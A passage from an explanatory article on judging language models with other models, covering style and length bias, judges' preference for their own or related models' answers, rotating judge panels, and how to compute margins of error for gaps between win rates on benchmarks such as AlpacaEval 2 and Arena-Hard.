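Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples in which the jargon-filled, vague or otherwise altered answer lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but their disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. This was because their preference for lists had roughly matched people's before retraining and was too weak afterwards.

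Newer judges can still differ sharply from people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. The AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3 per cent), while people preferred it 55.2 per cent of the time. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 710 and 36 points, respectively.

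The judge's preference was partly associated with surface style, but the study compared different stories, not edited versions of the same one, so it can't measure how much style contributed. It does show that a near-perfect win rate may be weak evidence of what readers prefer, even though the same kind of judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories.

Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of its four judges preferred long answers, while the fourth, from the Skywork series, had no such preference. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. Two judges might each agree with people 70 per cent of the time, but one might make scattered mistakes while the other mostly errs in favour of long answers. Only the second would systematically raise the rank of a wordy candidate.

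### How style control can remove quality and leave style in

Suppose voters comparing answers to maths questions care only about correctness, and toss a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. The opponent always gives a bare answer and is right half the time. The candidate gives a bare answer to half of the questions, and is also right half the time on those. On the other half, which are no easier, it writes out its working as a numbered list and is right 80 per cent of the time.

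The candidate wins 50 per cent of the comparisons that include no working and 65 per cent of those that do, for an overall win rate of 57.5 per cent. A regression with a term for lists will attribute the whole difference to the lists, even though the voters had no preference for them. The candidate's style-controlled win rate is then 50 per cent, which gives it no credit for its extra correct answers.

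Now suppose that a confident tone also sways the voters a little. A second candidate is right only half the time and never shows its working, but it always sounds certain and wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with the same opponent. The regression has no term for confidence, so the second candidate keeps its 55 per cent. The correction lowers the first candidate, which is more accurate, from 57.5 per cent to 50, so it falls behind the second.

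LMSYS says that its analysis is observational and that step-by-step explanation, for example, could increase both length and quality. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Both posts suggest further work, and LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials.

Loading time is a real example of the problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on people's votes, with style terms for length, markdown and loading time. People tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the result.

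Extended thinking delays a model's response, but it may also improve the answer. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts, though not on easy ones. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th, while applying all three controls put it 3rd. If the thinking improved some answers, part of the drop to 7th came from penalizing the model for those improvements.

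Adding more terms to the regression can reduce the effect of style that remains in the scores, but someone has to identify each trait and find a way to measure it. Some effects appear only when the data change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations already under way and found two new effects. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect.

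Giving both answers the same formatting before the judge sees them avoids some of these problems. *Judging the Judges* recommends either doing this or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Removing all markdown would make the formatting equal, but it would also make a useful table hard to read. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict helped less, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Neither approach removes a confident or flattering tone.

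### Is style part of quality?

There is a good case for controlling for formatting when ranking models. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned answers without markdown when other software called them. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th place to 5th. A developer who wanted headings could probably have got them with one extra line of instructions, so the original ranking penalised o3 for a default setting. Formatting is also easier to change than the substance of an answer, so it is an obvious thing to change when training a model to win comparisons. Feuer and colleagues think this is why one small fine-tuned model outranked GPT-4 in their tests.

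Style arguably should count, because people have to read the answers. Numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow, and a warning in bold is harder to miss. LMSYS accepts that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. Economists would also count these preferences as part of what a product is worth to its users. In a study of Arena's votes, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that users' tastes differ mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting. A single style coefficient averages over these differences, even though a model that most voters find too wordy may suit others well.

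A style-controlled ranking of people's votes estimates which model they would prefer if both presented their answers in the same way. This is useful to the developer of a voice assistant, whose users won't see any formatting. An uncontrolled ranking estimates which model people prefer when each answers in its usual style, which is more useful to someone choosing a chat app. Neither estimate is perfect. Controlling for style, for example, also removes some of the credit for useful explanation.

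The case for counting style is weaker for AI judges because it assumes that the judge favors the same things as the people who will read the answers. This seems roughly true for lists but clearly false for flattery. Removing every effect of style would therefore overcorrect for lists, while Arena-Hard's current terms for length and markdown don't correct for flattery. As with length, a better correction would remove only the credit that the judge gives beyond what people give.

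A developer can test how much of a high win rate depends on formatting. If a candidate scores 97 per cent, the developer can convert its answers to the reference model's format without changing the wording, then run the judge again. A fall to 85 per cent would mean that formatting had cut the candidate's losses from 15 in every 100 comparisons to 3. The candidate would deserve those extra wins only if its users liked the formatting as much as the judge does.

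## Do judges favour their own or related models?

A judge can favour an answer that it or a related model wrote, even when both answers have the same format. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards models from the judge's own developer or model series. Either could distort a leaderboard, because OpenAI and Google make the usual judges and many of the candidates.

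It is hard to work out how much of a judge's preference for its own outputs is justified by their quality. If GPT-4 Turbo prefers its own packing lists to a small model's 90 per cent of the time, that rate alone doesn't show whether it is biased or its lists are better that often.

### Biased, or just guessing?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions because a program can check the answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of the time this was justified because their answers were better. A choice is suspicious when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

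A judge can appear to favour its own answers when it simply can't tell which answers are right. Suppose a weak model is right on 30 of 100 problems and its opponent is right on the other 70. If the weak model judges these answers by picking at random, it votes for itself about 50 times, although it deserved only 30 votes. This looks like a 20-point bias towards itself, but the model would have picked at random whoever had written the answers.

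Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the excess into two parts. Let A be the share of problems on which the judge's own answer is better, u the chance that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and v the chance that it does so when its answer is better. Then

excess self-votes = (1 − A) × u − A × (1 − v).

The first part is the share of comparisons the judge wrongly awards to itself, and the second is the share it wrongly awards to its opponent. For the coin-tosser, A is 0.3 and both u and v are 0.5, so the excess is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20.

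As a control, the researchers then replaced the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and had the judge compare it with the same better answer. A judge that votes for bad answers only by mistake will do so about as often in both cases, so only the extra votes for its own bad answer count as self-preference.

They reran four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The results varied a lot between judges.

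| Judge | Task | Support for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over support for another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | multiple choice (MMLU) | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The small Llama model seems to have been guessing, while the two large models still favoured their own wrong answers by about 20 points. The results for the large models come from only 50 and 58 questions, because large models get few wrong. GPT-4 supported other models' inferior summaries more than its own.

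The 89.6 per cent is a share of a very generous starting figure, which counts all support for a judge's own inferior answer as self-preference. Researchers therefore can't cut every published estimate by nine-tenths. Open-ended tasks also have no answer key, so Roytburg and colleagues relied on other language models to decide which answer was worse.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference among answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to prompts from AlpacaEval. Each of the 20 then judged its own answers against others with almost the same score. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer in both of the orders in which the answers were shown, then subtracted how often it chose an equally good answer from another model when neither answer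 was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from 31 points in favour of a model's own answers (LongCat-Flash-Chat) to 23 points against them (Claude Sonnet 4.5). But these figures depend on the two models that did the scoring. If they slightly overrated Claude's answers, Claude would look biased against itself even when it was right to prefer other models' answers. Comparing different judges on the same answers avoids this problem.

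### Four model families judge one another

*Who Judges Matters*, by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), is the most careful study of family preference. It used four families of open models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Six pairs of families, two orders and four judges give 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge compared answers it had written itself, so the study measures family preference.

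A family's support from a judge is the average score its answers get in that judge's comparisons. An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if it wins in only one.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0 per cent and the others 46.0, a difference of 16 points, so it looks strongly biased. Yi's judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 49.7 per cent and the others 50.1.

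However, the four judges together also rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. Across the four families, this difference correlated at 0.95 with answer strength, as measured by a Bradley-Terry fit, so it mostly reflects how well each family writes.

A little algebra shows why. Write the support that judge j gives candidate family c as

0.5 + b_c + g_jc,

where b_c is how good the family's answers are on average and g_jc is any extra support from this particular judge. If the judges are the rows of a table and the candidates are its columns, the obvious comparison runs along a row. For family f it works out as 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff), which mixes quality with bias. Comparing the support that one family gets from different judges runs down a column and gives 4/3 × g_ff. The quality term has gone, because every judge saw the same answers.

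| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Row-wise difference (points) | Column-wise difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

(Llama's column-wise figure is 3.4 and not 3.3 because of rounding.)

Every model family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's. It had looked fair because it gave Yi's models an average mark, but the other judges gave them a poor one.

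The factor of 4/3 arises because each judge's support has a fixed total, so any extra for its own family comes from the other three. Each family therefore scores a little low with the other judges, which favour their own families too. Compared with the average of all four judges, the bonus is about 5 points.

A judge and a related model may also share a misconception. If both have learned that it is safe to run a gas stove inside a closed tent, the judge will approve of the related model's dangerous advice even if it doesn't favour that model in any other way. Whether the cause is favouritism or a shared misconception, the related model's score on a leaderboard will be too high.

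### How solid is the 6.7-point estimate?

Awuni and colleagues also had three annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one annotator for unreliable work. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. On these 248 pairs, the effect of a shared family on the verdict was 0.370 in log-odds, and 0.382 after the human verdict was added to the regression.

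If the judges had favoured related models only because those models gave better answers, the effect should have shrunk. The check is useful but fairly weak, because the two people disagreed on a third of the pairs and may both have missed the same small differences in quality.

A second run, with smaller judges at full numerical precision, gave an estimate of 6.6 points, close to the main estimate of 6.7. Across 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties, every estimate was positive, but they ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out Qwen's judge reduced the main estimate to 3.7. The evidence that these judges favour related models is therefore strong, but the size of the effect depends quite a lot on the set-up.

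One likely reason for the effect is that related models' writing is more predictable to a judge. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge gave to the first 400 characters of every answer. On average, judges gave each piece of text about twice the probability if it came from their own family. Adding this probability to the regression reduced the effect of a shared family by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

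This result doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61 per cent of family preference. Shared training data might make a related model's text easier for the judge to predict and, separately, make the judge more likely to prefer it. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the judge is partly rewarding quality. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable has nothing to do with the cause. To test for causation, an experiment would have to vary how predictable the answers are while keeping them equally good.

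The judges were also very sensitive to order, and swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain so many reversals. A judge that picks a given answer with probability p in either order reverses itself with probability 2p(1−p), which is never more than 50 per cent. Gemma's judge reversed itself on 78.8 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88 per cent of the time.

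Reversed pairs count as ties, so they contribute nothing to the 6.7 points. Among pairs where the order made no difference, the estimate was 21.1 points, which suggests that judges less affected by order could show a larger family preference. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, though, because Qwen's judge supplied far more of those pairs than Gemma's.

### Much larger effects among newer models

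*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the September 2026 study of medical questions, tested models that are two years newer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

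A model's rank in a list of eight converts to a win rate against the other seven. First place means seven wins out of seven, and each place lower means one fewer win, which reduces the win rate by 14.3 percentage points. The average self-preference of 1.22 places is therefore about 17 points. The table shows this conversion for each model.

| Model | Win rate by its own ranking (%) | Win rate by the other judges' rankings (%) | Difference (points) |
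|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7 | 62.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7 | 56.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8 | 47.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8 | 14.2 | 4.6 |

The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below average, but Sol ranked its own answers above its competitors' almost nine times out of ten. A developer who used Sol to evaluate itself would badly overestimate it if the other judges are right. The two Qwen models rarely ranked themselves near the top, but they also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

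A ceiling can hide self-preference, as it does for Claude Opus 5. The other judges gave it a win rate of 85.5 per cent, so its own verdicts could raise that by at most 14.5 points. They raised it by 13.9, which is only the fourth-largest difference. On the Elo scale, however, its gain is about 580 points, compared with about 390 for Sol.

A very accurate, unbiased judge could produce the same result. If Opus wrote the best answer to nearly every question, a perfect judge would put it first nearly every time, while less accurate judges would sometimes choose another answer. Changing the judge while keeping the answers fixed therefore can't fully separate bias from skill when the judge is also the strongest candidate. Skill is a poor explanation for the Qwen models' results, since a more accurate judge would rank weak answers lower.

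Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether Sol or the other judges rated Sol's answers more accurately.

Judges also ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours a sibling. Scores can give a different impression from ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked other models' answers down even more.

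### What self-preference does to AlpacaEval 2

The 6.7-point family preference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten in May 2026, where the median gap was 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues compare only the sizes of these figures, because a judge's average support across several opponents and a length-controlled win rate against one reference model measure different things. A preference would also reorder two neighbours only if the judge favoured one more than the other.

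The same preference for related models would change a win rate less near the ceiling. In the study's simplest regression, sharing a judge's family added 0.270 to the log-odds of winning. That would raise a win rate of 50 per cent to about 57 per cent, but a win rate of 97 per cent only to 97.7 per cent. Both increases equal 47 Elo points, and the second removes almost a quarter of the losses. A preference of this size can't turn an average candidate into one that scores 97 per cent, but it could easily decide which of two candidates at that level ranks first.

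In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and also judges the comparisons. If it favours its own writing, every other candidate's score is too low. Suppose this preference adds 0.270 to the reference answer's log-odds of winning each comparison. A candidate exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo would then score 43 per cent instead of 50. The other candidates would stay in the same order, because each loses the same amount in log-odds.

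The ranking can change if some candidates write like the judge. Many developers train models on answers from a stronger model, and a candidate trained on GPT-4's answers may write like it. Suppose two candidates are equally good and would each score 40 per cent with a fair judge. With the bonus for the reference model, a candidate that doesn't write like the judge would score about 34 per cent. One whose answers resembled GPT-4 Turbo's closely enough to get half that bonus would score about 37 per cent. That 3-point lead is nearly three times the median gap in the top ten.

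Judges can favour candidates trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. This bias is called preference leakage, a term from a 2026 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues. A rule against models judging their own family wouldn't prevent it when the candidate and judge come from different companies, and developers don't always disclose where their training data came from. Comparing scores from several unrelated judges would give some indication of the bias, since the candidate's advantage should shrink when the judge has no connection with the data.

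Dubois and colleagues tried a simple version of that comparison in 2024 by having three models judge the same five candidates. GPT-4 Turbo was apparently the reference model for all three judges, since it scores 50 per cent with each.

| Candidate | GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | Mistral Large as judge (%) | Claude 3 Opus as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
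| Mistral Large | 32.7 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2 | 34.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 28.9 | 16.7 |

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. Dubois and colleagues concluded that judges favour themselves, but that this bias is often smaller than the differences between models.

The table shows no clear sign that GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own reference answers. If it had, the other candidates should have done better with a different judge. All four did better with Mistral Large, but three did worse with Claude 3 Opus.

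Claude 3 Opus is a more likely case of self-preference. It scored the three other candidates 3 to 10 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, and itself 3 points higher. But a judge that was better at telling strong answers from weak ones might have done the same. Mistral Large scored itself 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it scored all the other candidates higher too. In log-odds, it raised its own score by 0.54, barely more than the 0.53 by which it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

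The stable order is reassuring for models that are far apart. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all but one of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were at least 7 points. The table has too few close pairs to show whether the order also holds for models a point apart, as those at the top of a leaderboard often are.

### Why did Gemini 2.5 drop 30 points?

The choice of judge makes a much larger difference on Arena-Hard v2.0. In the example from Kargi and Salinas, Gemini 2.5 scores 79.0 per cent in the official set-up, where it is also the judge, and 49.1 per cent when GPT-4.1 is the judge. On the Elo scale, Gemini goes from 230 points ahead of the reference model to 6 points behind it.

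Gemini may well favour its own answers, but the drop could also have other causes. Whenever GPT-4.1 judges Gemini, it compares Gemini's answer with one from o3-mini, a model related to GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favours o3-mini, Gemini's score will fall even if Gemini judges its own answers fairly.

The two judges may also differ in skill. Gemini 2.5 reasons at length before it gives a verdict, while GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so Gemini might detect errors in o3-mini's code or mathematics that GPT-4.1 misses.

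Other candidates' scores could help separate these explanations. If models from Anthropic and DeepSeek also lose about 236 Elo points when GPT-4.1 replaces Gemini as judge, the cause is probably how GPT-4.1 scores o3-mini, not how Gemini scores itself. If only Google's models fall, family preference is a much more likely cause. A third judge with no connection to Google or OpenAI would also help. A 30-point drop is more than four times the family preference among the open models of 2024 but smaller than the 42-point difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, so self-preference could be large enough to explain it.

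Judges and people also disagree about models for reasons other than self-preference. Kargi and Salinas found measurable self-preference in their data, but it didn't explain the main error in their ratings, which was that judges exaggerated the lead of strong models over weak ones.

### Does hiding the author's name help?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't tell the judge which model wrote each answer, which is sensible because labels can change verdicts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task that leaves no trace of writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

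Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Including them gives a small self-preference of 0.18 points.

The researchers then told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's. Judges raised their scores to about 4.9 for selections labelled as their own and lowered them to about 4.5 for those labelled as another model's. The true author made almost no difference.

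The medical study found a small effect in the opposite direction. When judges saw the real name of the model behind each answer, their self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. Unlike the label in the other experiment, a model's name also carries a reputation, so a judge may rate a famous rival more highly when it sees the name.

Hiding model names removes one possible source of bias without any downside, but most of the self-preference in the medical study appeared even when names were hidden. The judge can still respond to style, familiar wording or shared beliefs. This may be why self-preference vanished in the story task, where every model chose from the same ready-made sentences.

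Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it helped, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the control for guessing, found inconsistent effects, and the Qwen models favoured themselves more. Asking for separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority, looks more promising. In Yang and colleagues' study of 20 judges, this reduced the bias of the most biased judges by an average of 31.5 per cent.

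### Panels of judges

A benchmark can also use judges from several families, so that no single judge decides the result. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose that the judges take turns, with each prompt going to the next judge until all have done an equal share. This costs no more than using one judge for everything.

In one test, five models answered questions and also judged one another. When one randomly chosen model did all the judging, its top-ranked model differed from the full panel's 51 per cent of the time. This fell to 20 per cent when the models took turns judging and made the same total number of judgments.

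Much of this improvement comes from cancelling differences in strictness. If one judge gives everyone high marks and another gives everyone low marks, each candidate gets the same mixture. Self-preference doesn't cancel this way, because it affects only the judge's own answers. Rotating among five judges reduces it to a fifth, so a judge that favours its own model by 30 points would still add 6 points to that model's final score.

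The dilution is fair only if every candidate has a related judge on the panel and those judges are about equally biased. Often only some candidates have a related judge. In the four-family study, putting a judge related to one candidate on the panel changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the families. Awuni and colleagues advise against letting a candidate's family dominate the panel, and recommend reporting how the results change with the panel's membership.

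A stricter rule would exclude any judge related to either candidate. But different candidates would then be scored by different judges, so differences in how harshly judges score would again affect the results. For a benchmark with one reference model, it would be easier to publish each candidate's score with and without the votes from judges related to that candidate.

In the five-model test, the small Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. This probably reflects its weakness as a judge more than self-preference, because it gave all five models average marks between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10 and so could hardly tell them apart. Adding a judge like this does little to improve a panel.

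Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Suppose that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging the verdicts of n judges then reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two, and adding more could never raise the number above 2.3. Kohli (2026) makes a similar point about real panels in a paper called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Correlated errors are plausible because developers train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's outputs. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models that behave like them, which need not come from the same company.

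A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the models it tested on research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. If models from several companies all prefer AI writing to human writing, a mixed panel will agree on the wrong answer. This does little harm when every candidate is an AI model, but it would be a serious problem in a test of whether a model writes better contract clauses than a junior lawyer, because the judges' shared bias would favour the model.

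## When is a gap between two models larger than the noise?

Suppose model A has a win rate of 55 per cent on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and model B has 52 per cent. Even if the judges had no biases, A could be ahead by luck.

- The benchmark's authors could have picked 805 other prompts, some of which would have suited B better.
- Each candidate could have written a different answer to the same prompt, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.
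- The judge could have returned a different verdict on the same two answers.
- The developer could have used another judge.

A published margin of error normally comes from the spread of the verdicts across prompts. It may look as if it covers only the choice of prompts, but it covers a bit more than that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

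variance of the score = (V + W) / n.

Here n is the number of prompts, V is how much the candidate's expected result varies from prompt to prompt, and W is how much its result on a given prompt would vary if it answered again. The verdicts contain both kinds of variation, along with any random variation in the judge, so a margin calculated from them includes all three. The margin doesn't account for the choice of judge, because a different judge can move hundreds of verdicts in the same direction.

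Some evaluators instead rerun the whole test on the same prompts and report how much the score varies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this ignores the choice of prompts. A candidate that always gave the same answers might show no variation, yet its score would still change with a new set of prompts. Most papers report neither kind of margin. According to a figure cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16 per cent of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

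### Comparing two candidates on the same prompts

By the usual formula, √(p(1−p)/n), the standard errors of the two win rates are 1.75 points for A and 1.76 for B. If the two results were independent, their variances would add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2.48 points.

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 4.9 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be luck.

But both candidates answered the same prompts. On a prompt where the reference answer is poor, both will probably win, so some of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If r is the correlation between the two candidates' verdicts, the formula becomes

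SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

With r at 0.5, the standard error is 1.76 points and the margin is 3.4, down from 4.9 with no extra work. A 3-point gap is still within the margin, and would exceed it only if the correlation were above 0.62.

| Correlation between verdicts | Prompts on which A and B get different verdicts | 95% margin for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 4.9 |
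| 0.25 | 301 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 101 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 1.5 |

The middle column shows where the improvement comes from. At a correlation of 0.5, A wins about 112 prompts that B loses, and B wins about 88 that A loses. If the two candidates were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the gap is about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is what the formula gives when r is 0.5. But the main examples are tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and software repairs. The correlation could be higher or lower when a judge compares each model's answer with a shared reference answer.

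The correlation also depends on which two models are compared. Two versions of one model may get different verdicts on only 5 per cent of prompts. A 2-point gap would then be outside the margin, though it would probably be within the margin for models from different companies. A leaderboard that prints one margin beside each model can't show this, as Wang notes, because the margin for a gap depends on both models.

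The common check of whether two printed margins overlap is too strict. Each win rate here has a margin of about 3.4 points, so the ranges stop overlapping only at a gap of 6.9 points, twice what is needed at a correlation of 0.5. Ayyagari warns against this check and against the opposite mistake of checking whether each candidate is clearly above 50 per cent. Candidates at 80 and 78 per cent both clearly beat the reference model, but that is no evidence that one beats the other.

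Developers can work out in advance how many prompts they need. *evalci* (2026) describes a statistics package for model evaluations that includes a calculator for this. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3-point gap requires about 2,200 prompts if the two models' scores on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, and about 4,300 if the analysis ignores the pairing.

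### Several answers per prompt

A developer can also reduce the noise without writing 1,400 extra prompts, by having each candidate answer every prompt several times and averaging the results. With K answers per prompt, W shrinks to W/K, while V stays the same. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Two answers per prompt then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds, however many answers are averaged.

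Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap is 11 points if the models' overall scores are compared. Comparing the models question by question lowers it to 8 points, and also averaging each model's score over repeated answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

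It is unclear whether the same holds for judge-based win rates. If two-thirds of the variance in the gap between A and B came from randomness in the answers and verdicts, using four answers per prompt would reduce the margin from 3.4 points to 2.4. A 3-point gap would then exceed the margin, but the comparison would require four times as many judgments.

Four answers to each of 805 prompts give 3,220 results. Results for the same prompt are not independent, so they have to be averaged before the standard error is calculated. The same problem arises whenever prompts come in related groups. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a test that asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the groups gives 1.62.

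To reduce noise, one could lower the candidate's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but Miller advises against this. Suppose a candidate has a 51 per cent chance of a good answer to one prompt and 49 per cent to another. At temperature zero it might always succeed on one and always fail on the other. The difference between the prompts would then grow from 2 percentage points to 100, and averaging repeated answers to each prompt would not remove it. Lowering the temperature may also change the candidate's score.

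### Small sets of prompts

These formulas rely on the bell curve, which is a good approximation for 805 prompts at a middling win rate but works less well for small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true scores. In its tests of 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap ranges, which come from resampling the results, also did badly.

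The problem gets worse as win rates approach 100 per cent. If a candidate wins 98 of 100 comparisons, the standard formula gives a range of 95.3 to 100.7 per cent. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives 93.0 to 99.4 per cent. Developers run into this problem even on large benchmarks when they break the results down by topic, because a topic may have only a few dozen prompts.

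### Running the same judge ten times

In September 2026, Ayyagari tested whether fixing a judge's version and setting its temperature to zero removes its randomness, as many developers assume. The test used four judges and ten candidates on AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard, and each judge saw the same answers ten times.

Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave different verdicts on 4.9 per cent of Arena-Hard comparisons and 5.3 per cent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for only 12.5 per cent of comparisons, and on those any two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time.

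The cause is uncertain. Cloud services process many requests together, which can change the order of additions inside the model and therefore the rounding. They may also send different requests to different hardware. Ayyagari treats both explanations as hypotheses because an outside user can't test them.

The overall ranking barely changed. Gemini's top one, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Two Llama models swapped places on AlpacaEval 2 in four of the runs, but their win rates were only 0.3 percentage points apart, at 39.6 and 39.3 per cent.

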